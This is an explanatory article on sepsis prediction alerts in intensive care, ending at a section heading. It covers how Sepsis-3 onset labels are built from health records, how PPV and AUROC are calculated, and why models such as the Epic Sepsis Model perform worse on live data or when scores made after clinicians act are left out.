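# Sepsis Alerts in Intensive Care: Why Models Trained on Past Records Falter on Live Data

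## Sepsis in intensive care and how a prediction model becomes an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The infection often starts in the lungs or abdomen, but the organs that fail may be far from it. A patient with pneumonia, for example, can lose kidney function, blood pressure and consciousness. Sepsis prediction models are computer programs that use the measurements in a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely it is that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within the next few hours. Hospitals use them to alert nurses and doctors. Developers usually build these models from the records of patients whose care has ended, but hospitals run them on records that are still being filled in. Many of the problems with sepsis alerts come from this difference.

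Sepsis is common enough to make even a modest improvement worthwhile. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths worldwide. The earlier estimate for 2017 was about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths. COVID-19 explains part of the difference, but the newer study also used a broader definition, which included more cases where the records showed an infection and a failing organ but no diagnosis of sepsis.

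### What counts as sepsis

Several definitions of sepsis remain in use. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues published the current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (2016). Its criteria, which hospitals can compute from a patient's record, are suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and adds up the grades.

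| Organ system | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (blood oxygen pressure divided by the fraction of oxygen breathed in, mm Hg) | below 400 | below 300 | below 100, on breathing support |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per µL) | below 150 | below 100 | below 20 |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | above 12.0 |
| Circulation | mean arterial pressure below 70 mm Hg | low-dose dopamine, or any dobutamine | high-dose dopamine, epinephrine or norepinephrine |
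| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale, 15 is fully alert) | 13–14 | 10–12 | below 6 |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | above 5.0, or urine below 200 mL a day |

Both points can come from one organ, as when creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL, or from two, as with a platelet count of 140 and a bilirubin of 1.5. Among general hospital patients with suspected infection, those with a score of two or more had about a 10% risk of death. Septic shock is the severe form, in which a patient who has received adequate fluids still needs vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels) and still has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, a sign of tissue under strain. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

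### Why hours matter

Treatment consists mainly of antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors if fluids fail, and removal of the source of infection, for instance by draining an abscess. The current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, to patients with septic shock and to those who probably or definitely have sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid work-up first, then antimicrobials within three hours if the concern persists.

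The evidence behind those time limits is weaker than their precision implies. The panel started from 42 observational studies with 190,896 patients and added two later observational studies and two randomised trials. Patients who received antibiotics earlier died less often, most consistently in septic shock, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include no difference. Mortality was not lower with earlier treatment in either trial, although both enrolled mainly patients without shock, and treatment times in their arms differed by well under three hours. The panel graded the certainty of this evidence as very low. The observational studies did not assign patients to early or late treatment at random. A patient with obvious pneumonia and collapsing blood pressure gets antibiotics fast while one with vague symptoms waits, so statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effect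 of the delay from differences between the patients.

Hasty treatment also does harm. Prescott and colleagues estimate that roughly 10–30% of patients treated for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial illness. Antibiotics expose these patients to side effects without benefit, and unnecessary use breeds resistant bacteria. An alert can therefore help only if it reaches staff before they would have acted anyway and the patient has sepsis.

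### Why intensive care makes recognition harder

No single test can confirm or rule out sepsis. Blood cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow the infecting organism, are positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, according to Prescott and colleagues, and doctors identify a pathogen by any method in 60–70%. Results seldom arrive before treatment has to start.

Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether a patient treated for sepsis had an infection. In *Moderate positive predictive value of a multiplex real-time PCR on whole blood*, a study of a rapid blood test, investigators reviewed the full records of 325 patients admitted to intensive care and treated for presumed sepsis. They judged infection confirmed in 65%, uncertain in 27% and ruled out in 8%. The study included only patients with the relevant blood samples on file, fewer than half of those eligible, so the proportions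 may differ elsewhere.

Sepsis is harder to identify in intensive care because many patients there show the same signs for other reasons. A patient who has just had heart surgery may be on a ventilator, sedated and receiving norepinephrine, and so score SOFA points for lungs, brain and circulation without any infection. Singer and colleagues tested qSOFA, a three-item bedside check of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It predicted death about as well as the full SOFA score outside intensive care, but less well than SOFA inside it. They thought the likely reason was that vasopressors, sedatives and ventilators alter what qSOFA measures. A prediction model that uses the same vital signs has the same problem.

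Infection is also common in these units. *Update on vitamin D role in severe infections and sepsis* summarises a one-day survey by Vincent and colleagues of 15,202 intensive-care patients in 88 countries, which found suspected or proven infection in 54%. Only 22% of those infections had begun in the unit. The pattern was similar for sepsis in one Tanzanian hospital. *Prevalence, outcomes, and predictors of mortality among adult intensive care unit patients* reports sepsis in 103 of 248 patients there, and only 13 of the 103 developed it during their stay. If that holds more widely, most sepsis in intensive care is already present on admission, and a model can give advance warning only of the remaining cases.

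### The records behind the models

Training a model takes thousands of detailed patient records, and few hospitals release theirs, so researchers have relied on a handful of public databases. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lapp, Roper and colleagues, 2023) reviews 36 models that update a patient's risk as new measurements come in, 12 of them for sepsis or its complications. Twenty-one of the 36 used some version of MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, and three used the eICU Collaborative Research Database.

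MIMIC-IV, the current version, comes from one teaching hospital in Boston, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The eICU database covers more than 200,000 stays in 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States that shared a remote-monitoring service. Developers tend to train on MIMIC, and those who also test on outside data tend to use eICU. Only four of the 36 studies that Lapp and colleagues reviewed included such a test.

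Neither database has one row per patient. In MIMIC-IV's laboratory table a row is a single result, and a patient who spends a week in intensive care leaves hundreds of them. An invented but typical row has these main fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject_id | 10999999 | the patient, under a code number |
| hadm_id | 20999999 | the hospital stay |
| itemid | 50813 | the test, here blood lactate |
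| charttime | 2153-03-14 08:40 | when staff drew the sample |
| storetime | 2153-03-14 09:25 | when the result became available |
| valuenum | 3.1 | the result |
| valueuom | mmol/L | the unit |

Dates in MIMIC fall in the future because its curators shift each patient's dates forward by a random amount to protect privacy, without changing the intervals between events. The eICU database gives no dates and records times as minutes from admission to the unit. Heart rate, blood pressure and other bedside readings are stored in separate tables with similar fields, and those tables contain hundreds of millions of rows.

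### From historical record to alert

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the route data take from bedside to model into three stages. Staff and devices first enter data in the hospital's systems. Engineers then extract those data into simplified tables, and researchers convert the tables into a form a statistical model can use. Each stage can introduce errors, such as "test patients" that software staff created to try out an update, or records linked to the wrong admission.

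For a sepsis model the end product is usually an hourly table. The researcher lays a grid of hours over each stay and fills every cell with the latest available value. Suppose that the lactate result above belongs to a patient whom the researcher, looking back over the finished record, judges to have met the definition of sepsis at 14:00. Part of that patient's table might look like this:

| Time | Heart rate | Mean arterial pressure | Lactate | Creatinine | Label |
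|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 94 | 76 | none yet | 1.1 | 0 |
| 08:00 | 101 | 72 | none yet | 1.1 | 1 |
| 09:00 | 108 | 69 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 10:00 | 112 | 66 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1 |

The last column is the label, the answer the model has to learn. It depends on the prediction horizon, the period after a score within which sepsis must begin for the score to count as correct. Here the horizon is six hours, so every row from 08:00 onwards is labelled 1. Horizons usually run from 4 to 24 hours, according to the review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026).

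Fitting comes next. In a logistic regression, one of the commonest methods, the model computes

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is a measurement from the row and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the labels in the training table as probable as possible. Tree-based models replace the weighted sum with the combined output of many small decision trees, and neural networks replace it with layers of such sums, but all of them turn a row of measurements into a number between 0 and 1. The researcher keeps some patients out of the fitting and tests the model on them. Albu and colleagues advise making that split before any other processing, and they warn against temporal leaks, in which information from later in the stay slips into an earlier row. A leak of this kind makes a model look better on paper than it can ever be at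 the bedside.

To turn a model's score into an alert, the hospital picks a threshold, say 0.10. When a patient's score passes it, the software flags the chart or messages a nurse. The nurse goes to the bedside, repeats the vital signs and decides whether to call a doctor, who may order a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics, or may conclude that the patient is only recovering from surgery. Some hospitals have a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside. Prescott and colleagues suggest such a protocol, based on low-certainty evidence. How staff respond also depends on how often earlier alerts were wrong.

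### The same model on live data

Once the model is in use, the record system collects the data for each prediction when it is needed, instead of using a table prepared in advance. According to Albu and colleagues, either a timer or an event, such as a new laboratory result, makes the system request a prediction. The system gathers the patient's data with the same queries that the engineers used for extraction and sends them to a prediction service. That service prepares the data, runs the model and returns a score, which staff see as an alert or a flag.

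Albu and colleagues describe the extraction and preparation as identical to those used in model building. Identical code can still produce a different row, because live data contain only what has arrived. A nurse drew the lactate sample at 08:40, but the laboratory did not file the result of 3.1 until 09:25. A researcher who places results by sampling time puts it in the 09:00 row, although in the unit that cell was still empty at 09:00. If the lactate pushed the score past 0.10, the model would have triggered an alert at 09:00 in the researcher's test, but not until its next run in the unit.

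Much of the published experience with live sepsis alerts comes from four systems. The Epic Sepsis Model is supplied with the widely used Epic health record. Its 2018 version is a regression model, and its 2022 successor is a tree-based model that hospitals can train on their own patients. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, grew out of a septic-shock score that Henry and colleagues developed in 2015 on 16,025 patients in an earlier version of MIMIC. COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, marks a case as indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. Sepsis Watch, from Duke University, combines a neural network with a team of nurses who follow the network's scores on a dashboard and telephone doctors in the emergency department.

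### How to measure an alert

Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis, and a model that flags 80 of those 100 along with 135 of the 900 others.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| No alert | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it leaves alone: 765 out of 900, or 0.85. A nurse who has just received an alert needs a different figure, the positive predictive value or PPV, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It follows from the other two and from the prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition:

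PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With a prevalence of 10%, this gives (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.215, or about 0.37. That matches the table, where 80 of 215 alerts are true. Nearly two in three alerts are false, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both seem good.

Raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the PPV only to 0.41, whereas raising specificity from 0.85 to 0.95 increases it to 0.64, because far more patients are without sepsis than with it. Prevalence matters most. At 1%, the original model's PPV falls to about 0.05. Prescott and colleagues cite a real example from ambulances, where the stakes and the patients differ from those in intensive care but the formula is the same. Across 221,429 prehospital records, the early-warning score NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73.1%,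 a specificity of 81.6% and a PPV of 6.5%. Those figures imply that fewer than 2 patients in 100 had sepsis.

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. For example, if two cases score 0.7 and 0.4 and three non-cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calculation does not use prevalence, so the AUROC is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms a unit will get.

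The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 0.20, sepsis follows within the horizon about 20 times in 100. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration, and a threshold fixed at 0.10 then behaves as 0.20 did before.

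Lead time is the interval between the first correct alert and either the onset of sepsis or the moment when clinicians recognise it. Suppose the patient in the hourly table triggers a live alert at 10:00, a doctor independently suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 11:30, and the finished record puts onset at 14:00. The lead time is four hours if measured to onset but ninety minutes if measured to recognition. The alert could have brought treatment forward by at most ninety minutes.

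## How sepsis onset is labelled after the fact

Researchers label sepsis by running a rule over each patient's completed record. The rule determines which patients count as septic and from which hour. Most researchers start from the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. But the record has no field for when a doctor first suspected infection, and the definition doesn't specify whether sepsis begins with the suspicion or with the organ failure.

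### Computing onset under Sepsis-3

*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure for labelling intensive-care records. The procedure treats a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together in time as evidence that a doctor suspected infection.

1. Find every blood culture and the start of every antibiotic course. A course counts only if the patient received at least two doses within 96 hours, which removes single preventive doses.
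2. Pair them. If the antibiotic came first, the culture must follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours. The earlier of the two is the time of suspected infection.
3. Open a window around that time, for example from 24 hours before it to 12 hours after, and calculate the SOFA score for each hour.
4. Look for the first hour at which the score is at least two points above its initial value. A patient who has such an hour has sepsis.
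5. Set the onset at the hour of the SOFA rise, at the time of suspected infection, or at whichever came first. Researchers use all three.

An invented patient shows how this works:

| Time | Event | SOFA score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | Arrives in the unit, platelets 130 | 1 |
| Tuesday 03:00 | Creatinine rises to 1.4 | 2 |
| Tuesday 07:00 | Mean arterial pressure falls to 66 | 3 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | First antibiotic dose | 3 |
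| Tuesday 15:00 | Nurse draws a blood culture | 3 |
| Tuesday 18:00 | Second antibiotic dose | 3 |

The antibiotic and the culture are five hours apart, so they form a valid pair, and the time of suspected infection is 10:00. At 07:00, the SOFA score first reaches two points above its starting value. Onset is 10:00 if it is defined by suspected infection, and 07:00 if it is defined by the SOFA rise or by whichever comes first. With a six-hour prediction horizon, the researcher labels every row from 01:00 or 04:00 as positive, depending on the definition.

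Staff could not have identified this onset at the time. At 07:00 a nurse could see the low blood pressure and raised creatinine, but the patient had had no culture or antibiotic, so the rule was not met. The single antibiotic dose at 10:00 might have been preventive. The record had both an antibiotic and a culture by 15:00, and the second dose at 18:00 confirmed the course, eleven hours after the onset that the rule assigns. When the culture comes first, the wait can last three days, because the antibiotic may follow up to 72 hours later. A label can use future information as long as none of it enters the model's inputs, but this means that a hospital can check a live alert against Sepsis-3 only hours or days later.

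Researchers also differ over details that look minor. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit*, an early modelling study, used a window from 48 hours before suspicion to 24 hours after and measured the rise in score from the start of that window. Others measure it from the lowest score so far. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also call their label Sepsis-3, but it requires a two-point rise in qSOFA, the three-item bedside check, instead of SOFA. The eICU database has too few blood cultures for the pairing step, so *Spectral clustering of risk score trajectories stratifies sepsis patients by clinical outcome* identified suspected infection from billing codes instead.

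Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of the choice in step 5. They trained a tree-based model, a neural network and a survival model on MIMIC-III, the earlier version of the Boston database, once under each onset rule. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 867 to 2,178. The tree-based model had an AUROC of 0.83 with onset at the SOFA rise, 0.87 at suspicion and 0.83 at the earlier of the two. The weakest model had a higher AUROC under the easiest rule (0.84) than the strongest model had under the hardest (0.83), so a reader who compared two papers without checking their onset rules could pick the wrong model.

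Much of that gap came from differences in which patients were included. The study excluded anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering the unit, and each rule excluded different people. When Cohen and colleagues applied the strictest exclusion under every rule, the tree-based model's advantage under the suspicion rule shrank from about four AUROC points to two.

The label can also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). For patients like these, a model that accurately predicted onset four hours ahead would prompt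 treatment three hours later than the clinicians recommended. However, the study used only eight cases, and clinicians may think of sepsis sooner when reading a vignette than on a busy shift.

### Definitions made for other purposes

Two US government agencies have their own definitions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services judge hospitals on a quality measure, the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1). It uses the older systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria of abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white-cell count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count cases nationally with the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE). The table gives the versions that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) computed from health records in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and also includes billing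 codes.

| Definition | Main use | What the record must contain | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | Culture and antibiotics, with a SOFA rise of 2 or more | Culture or antibiotics |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Two or more SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction | When these criteria are present |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction | Earliest of these events |
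| Billing codes | Payment | A sepsis diagnosis code | None |

Each definition mislabels patients in its own way. Dutta and colleagues note that the infection criteria of Sepsis-3 identify more true cases than those of ASE, but also more false ones. SIRS criteria are broader still. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, SIRS flagged 92% of the patients with suspected infection who died within 28 days, but also 59% of those who survived. Billing codes depend on how each hospital and department bills, and they don't include the hour of onset, so anyone who trains a model on them has to get the onset time from another source.

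A high AUROC may therefore mean only that the label was easy to predict. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found higher pooled AUROCs for models with billing-code labels. It attributes this to the codes marking a later stage, when clinicians have already confirmed the diagnosis, whereas models with Sepsis-3 labels have the harder task of finding sepsis earlier.

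### Whether the new SOFA score changes the labels

In October 2025 a revised score, SOFA-2, succeeded the 1996 version. It allows a fingertip oxygen reading in place of a blood-gas result, accounts for newer kinds of breathing support, adjusts urine output for body weight and gives fewer points for a low dose of norepinephrine.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, applied the Sepsis-3 definition with both the old SOFA score and SOFA-2 to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection, from MIMIC-IV, eICU and an Amsterdam database. The two scores gave the same label for 89.6% of patients. SOFA-2 alone labelled 6.8% as septic, and the old score alone labelled 3.5%. About 7% of the patients who were septic under the old score lost the label under SOFA-2, and about 13% of those septic under SOFA-2 were not septic under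 the old score.

The two versions also differ on onset times. Of the 33,701 patients whom both labelled septic, 61% had the same onset hour, 23% had an earlier one under SOFA-2 and 16% had an earlier one under the old score. Mortality in intensive care was 15.6% among patients whom both versions labelled septic, 9.2% among those labelled only by SOFA-2, 8.3% among those labelled only by the old score and 6.7% among those labelled by neither. Each version thus identifies some seriously ill patients whom the other misses, and Zhu and colleagues advise using both until experts validate new sepsis criteria.

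The two versions of SOFA differ far more in their scores than in the sepsis labels they produce. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* reports that only 24.5% of intensive-care admissions had the same total under both versions on the first day. The labels can still agree because they depend on a rise of two points, and a patient whose total is one point lower throughout can still rise by two. If a hospital moves to SOFA-2, most of its labels may stay the same, but a model that takes the SOFA total as an input would receive different numbers for most patients.

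### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They first trained it locally on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the label. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Staff did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence the cultures and antibiotics from which the labels come. The analysis covered 198,494 encounters, and in 68% of them the patient went home from the emergency department.

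| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time at that threshold | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

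The model had its highest AUROC, 0.94, under SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. A likely reason is that the SEP-1 label consists mostly of vital signs and laboratory values, which are also the model's inputs, while the other two labels depend partly on a doctor's decisions. PPV was highest, at 11.4%, under Sepsis-3, the most common of the three labels. A hospital could therefore make the model look better by reporting its AUROC under one label and its PPV under another.

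The fourth row matters more for inpatient care. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 over all encounters. Much of the model's success over all encounters came from separating people with minor complaints, who went home, from people ill enough to stay.

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated individual scores by the patient's location at the time, using Sepsis-3 and an eight-hour horizon. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. In their view, it declined because nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal measurements and a raised risk of sepsis, so the scores are close together and rank patients poorly. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

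### Suspicion and treatment as inputs

Sepsis-3 and ASE both treat cultures and antibiotics as evidence of infection, so their labels depend on what doctors did as well as what happened to the patient. If a model's inputs include the same actions, it can learn, for example, that a patient on antibiotics is likely to have a positive label soon. Its prediction will often be correct, but it comes after the doctor has acted.

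Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and its developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The study counted patients as having sepsis if they met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if they had a diagnosis code plus two SIRS criteria and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time.

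Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap in an interview for Malcom's university news article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model had therefore learnt to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The two sides had used different definitions, and he thought Epic's was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of an error in its analysis.

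Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much of version 1's accuracy depended on scores from after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, from a period that includes the dates of the 2021 study, so the two results are not independent. Sepsis occurred in 3,766, and in 85% of those cases staff had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took the highest score in each stay, first from all scores, then only from those before the patient met the criteria, and finally only from those before the first such order.

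| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC of a comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues built the comparison model in the last column without any information on orders, using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Part of the decline therefore comes from judging the models earlier, when the record holds less. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. Version 1 lost 0.15 and the comparison model 0.09, so the difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much version 1 gained from the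 clinicians' actions.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published findings of positive effects on patients. Even if those effects are real, they would not show whether the score rises before or after a doctor suspects sepsis.

Version 2 does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that its AUROC across four health systems fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when the study counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

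Dutta and colleagues also report no loss under Sepsis-3 when they discarded scores made after the first culture or antibiotic order. This finding is weaker than it looks because their Sepsis-3 onset is itself the time of the culture or the antibiotics, which left almost no scores to discard for the septic patients. A lactate test is not part of that onset rule, and when they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same comparison. This suggests the mix of patients also changed, so the fall in AUROC does not cleanly measure dependence on clinicians. Wong and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran both versions on the same patients, and version 2 kept its lead before clinicians acted. However, staff in those hospitals saw version 2's alerts,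 which may have prompted some of the orders.

### Clinical judgement as a predictive shortcut

In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make a general argument about this problem and distinguish it from temporal leaks. A lactate order already in the record when the model runs is not a leak. The model may use it, and it may improve the prediction. Yang and colleagues object to presenting that improvement as evidence that the model can warn staff before they suspect anything.

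The argument starts with how a doctor's suspicion reaches the model. Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 70% of patients who have it and in 10% of those who do not. Suppose also that they order a lactate test for 90% of the patients they suspect and for 20% of the others. The test then appears in the records of 69% of septic patients and 27% of the rest. The difference of 42 points is the product of two gaps:

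(0.70 − 0.10) × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.42

How much a test order reveals about infection depends on how well doctors recognise infection and how much more often they order tests when they suspect it. If a hospital tests every patient on arrival, the order carries no information, however good the doctors are.

Lead time can hide the same dependence. Yang and colleagues split it into two parts:

onset − alert = (recognition − alert) + (onset − recognition)

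In the earlier example, the doctor acted at 11:30 and onset was at 14:00. If the alert had come at 12:30 instead of 10:00, a study measuring lead time to onset would still have counted 1.5 hours of warning, although the doctor had acted an hour before the alert. Yang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which doctors are always right and order a test at hour 1, and the model receives the order at hour 2. The model has a perfect AUROC and its lead time to onset can be arbitrarily long, but it never gives the doctors new information.

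A model of this kind also transfers poorly between groups of patients. In another constructed example, it learns from two equally large groups. Clinicians' suspicion is correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. The model gives a risk of 0.75 whenever the record contains the test order, and its accuracy is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, where clinicians most need help.

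The mathematics is sound, but it shows only what can happen. Yang and colleagues analysed no patient data, and their cases assume that the model has no other useful input, whereas real models also receive blood pressure, creatinine and much else. Version 1's results before treatment fit the argument well. Version 2's fit it less well, and Yang and colleagues cite them as a reason to test each model separately. A model that depends on suspicion can still help by ranking the patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, or by drawing attention to a worrying test that nobody followed up.

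Testing the argument requires a marker for when clinicians recognised sepsis, and every available marker is flawed. A lactate order was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, but 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, bundles of tests that a doctor requests together, and some of those tests may have been routine. Counting predictions only up to a routine test discards later ones made before anyone suspected sepsis, which can make the model look worse than it is. The model can also look better than it is if a nurse worries for an hour before anyone places an order, because its input still includes the extra blood-pressure readings from that hour. Yang and colleagues add that stopping earlier changes which patients and time spans remain, so a fall in AUROC is not an exact measure of the contribution of clinical judgement. The same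 caution applies to the estimate of 0.06 for version 1.

One proposed remedy is to establish independently when each patient's deterioration became recognisable. Reviewers would read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing the outcome or the model's scores, and mark when the evidence was first sufficient to recognise the deterioration. Researchers would then check how well the model detects recognisable deterioration, how many false alerts it produces, and whether its alerts come before the first order. This would be slow and expensive, and the reviewers would still depend partly on tests that someone had ordered on suspicion.

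### Patients whom nobody cultured or treated

Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics cannot have sepsis. If the invented patient's doctor had attributed the low blood pressure to dehydration and ordered neither, the measurements up to 10:00 would have been the same, but every label would have been 0. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out any sepsis that staff never treated.

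An alert could do most good for patients whose sepsis is untreated, but these patients are labelled as not having sepsis. A model trained on these labels learns to give low scores to similar patients, and in testing, a correct alert for one of them counts as a false alarm. Suppose 110 patients have sepsis, staff treat 100 of them, and a model flags 80 of the treated patients and 6 of the untreated. The study will report a sensitivity of 80% and count the six alerts that could have done most good as false alarms.

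The number of such patients is hard to determine. The composite definition that Kamran and colleagues used can classify a patient as septic from SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction alone. Of their 3,766 sepsis cases, 228 (6%) had no treatment or test order. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that clinicians missed, while others may have had abnormal signs for another reason.

The opposite error, labelling sepsis where there is none, is common in intensive care. Patients recovering from heart surgery already score SOFA points without an infection. If one of them also receives antibiotics as a precaution and has a culture taken because of a fever, the rule records sepsis. Cohen and colleagues excluded patients from the cardiothoracic surgical unit because they expected such false labels, but a hospital running a live model in such a unit cannot exclude them.

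Doctors who read whole charts can correct both errors, but they disagree with one another, and few research groups can afford to have them read tens of thousands of stays. Weissman and colleagues propose that models instead predict outcomes that match the decisions clinicians face at the bedside, such as when to start antibiotics. Reviewers could apply that standard to a patient nobody treated, but the label would then depend on the reviewers' judgement instead of the treating doctor's.

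## Evaluating a score that is recalculated every few minutes

After labeling every hour of a stay, a researcher still has to decide which of the model's scores to compare with those labels. Version 2 of the Epic model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays three days has 288 of them. Measures such as sensitivity and PPV are designed for one result per patient, as with a pregnancy test. Researchers have three main ways of fitting a series of scores to these measures, and the choice can change a model's AUROC by more than 0.2.

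### Three test designs

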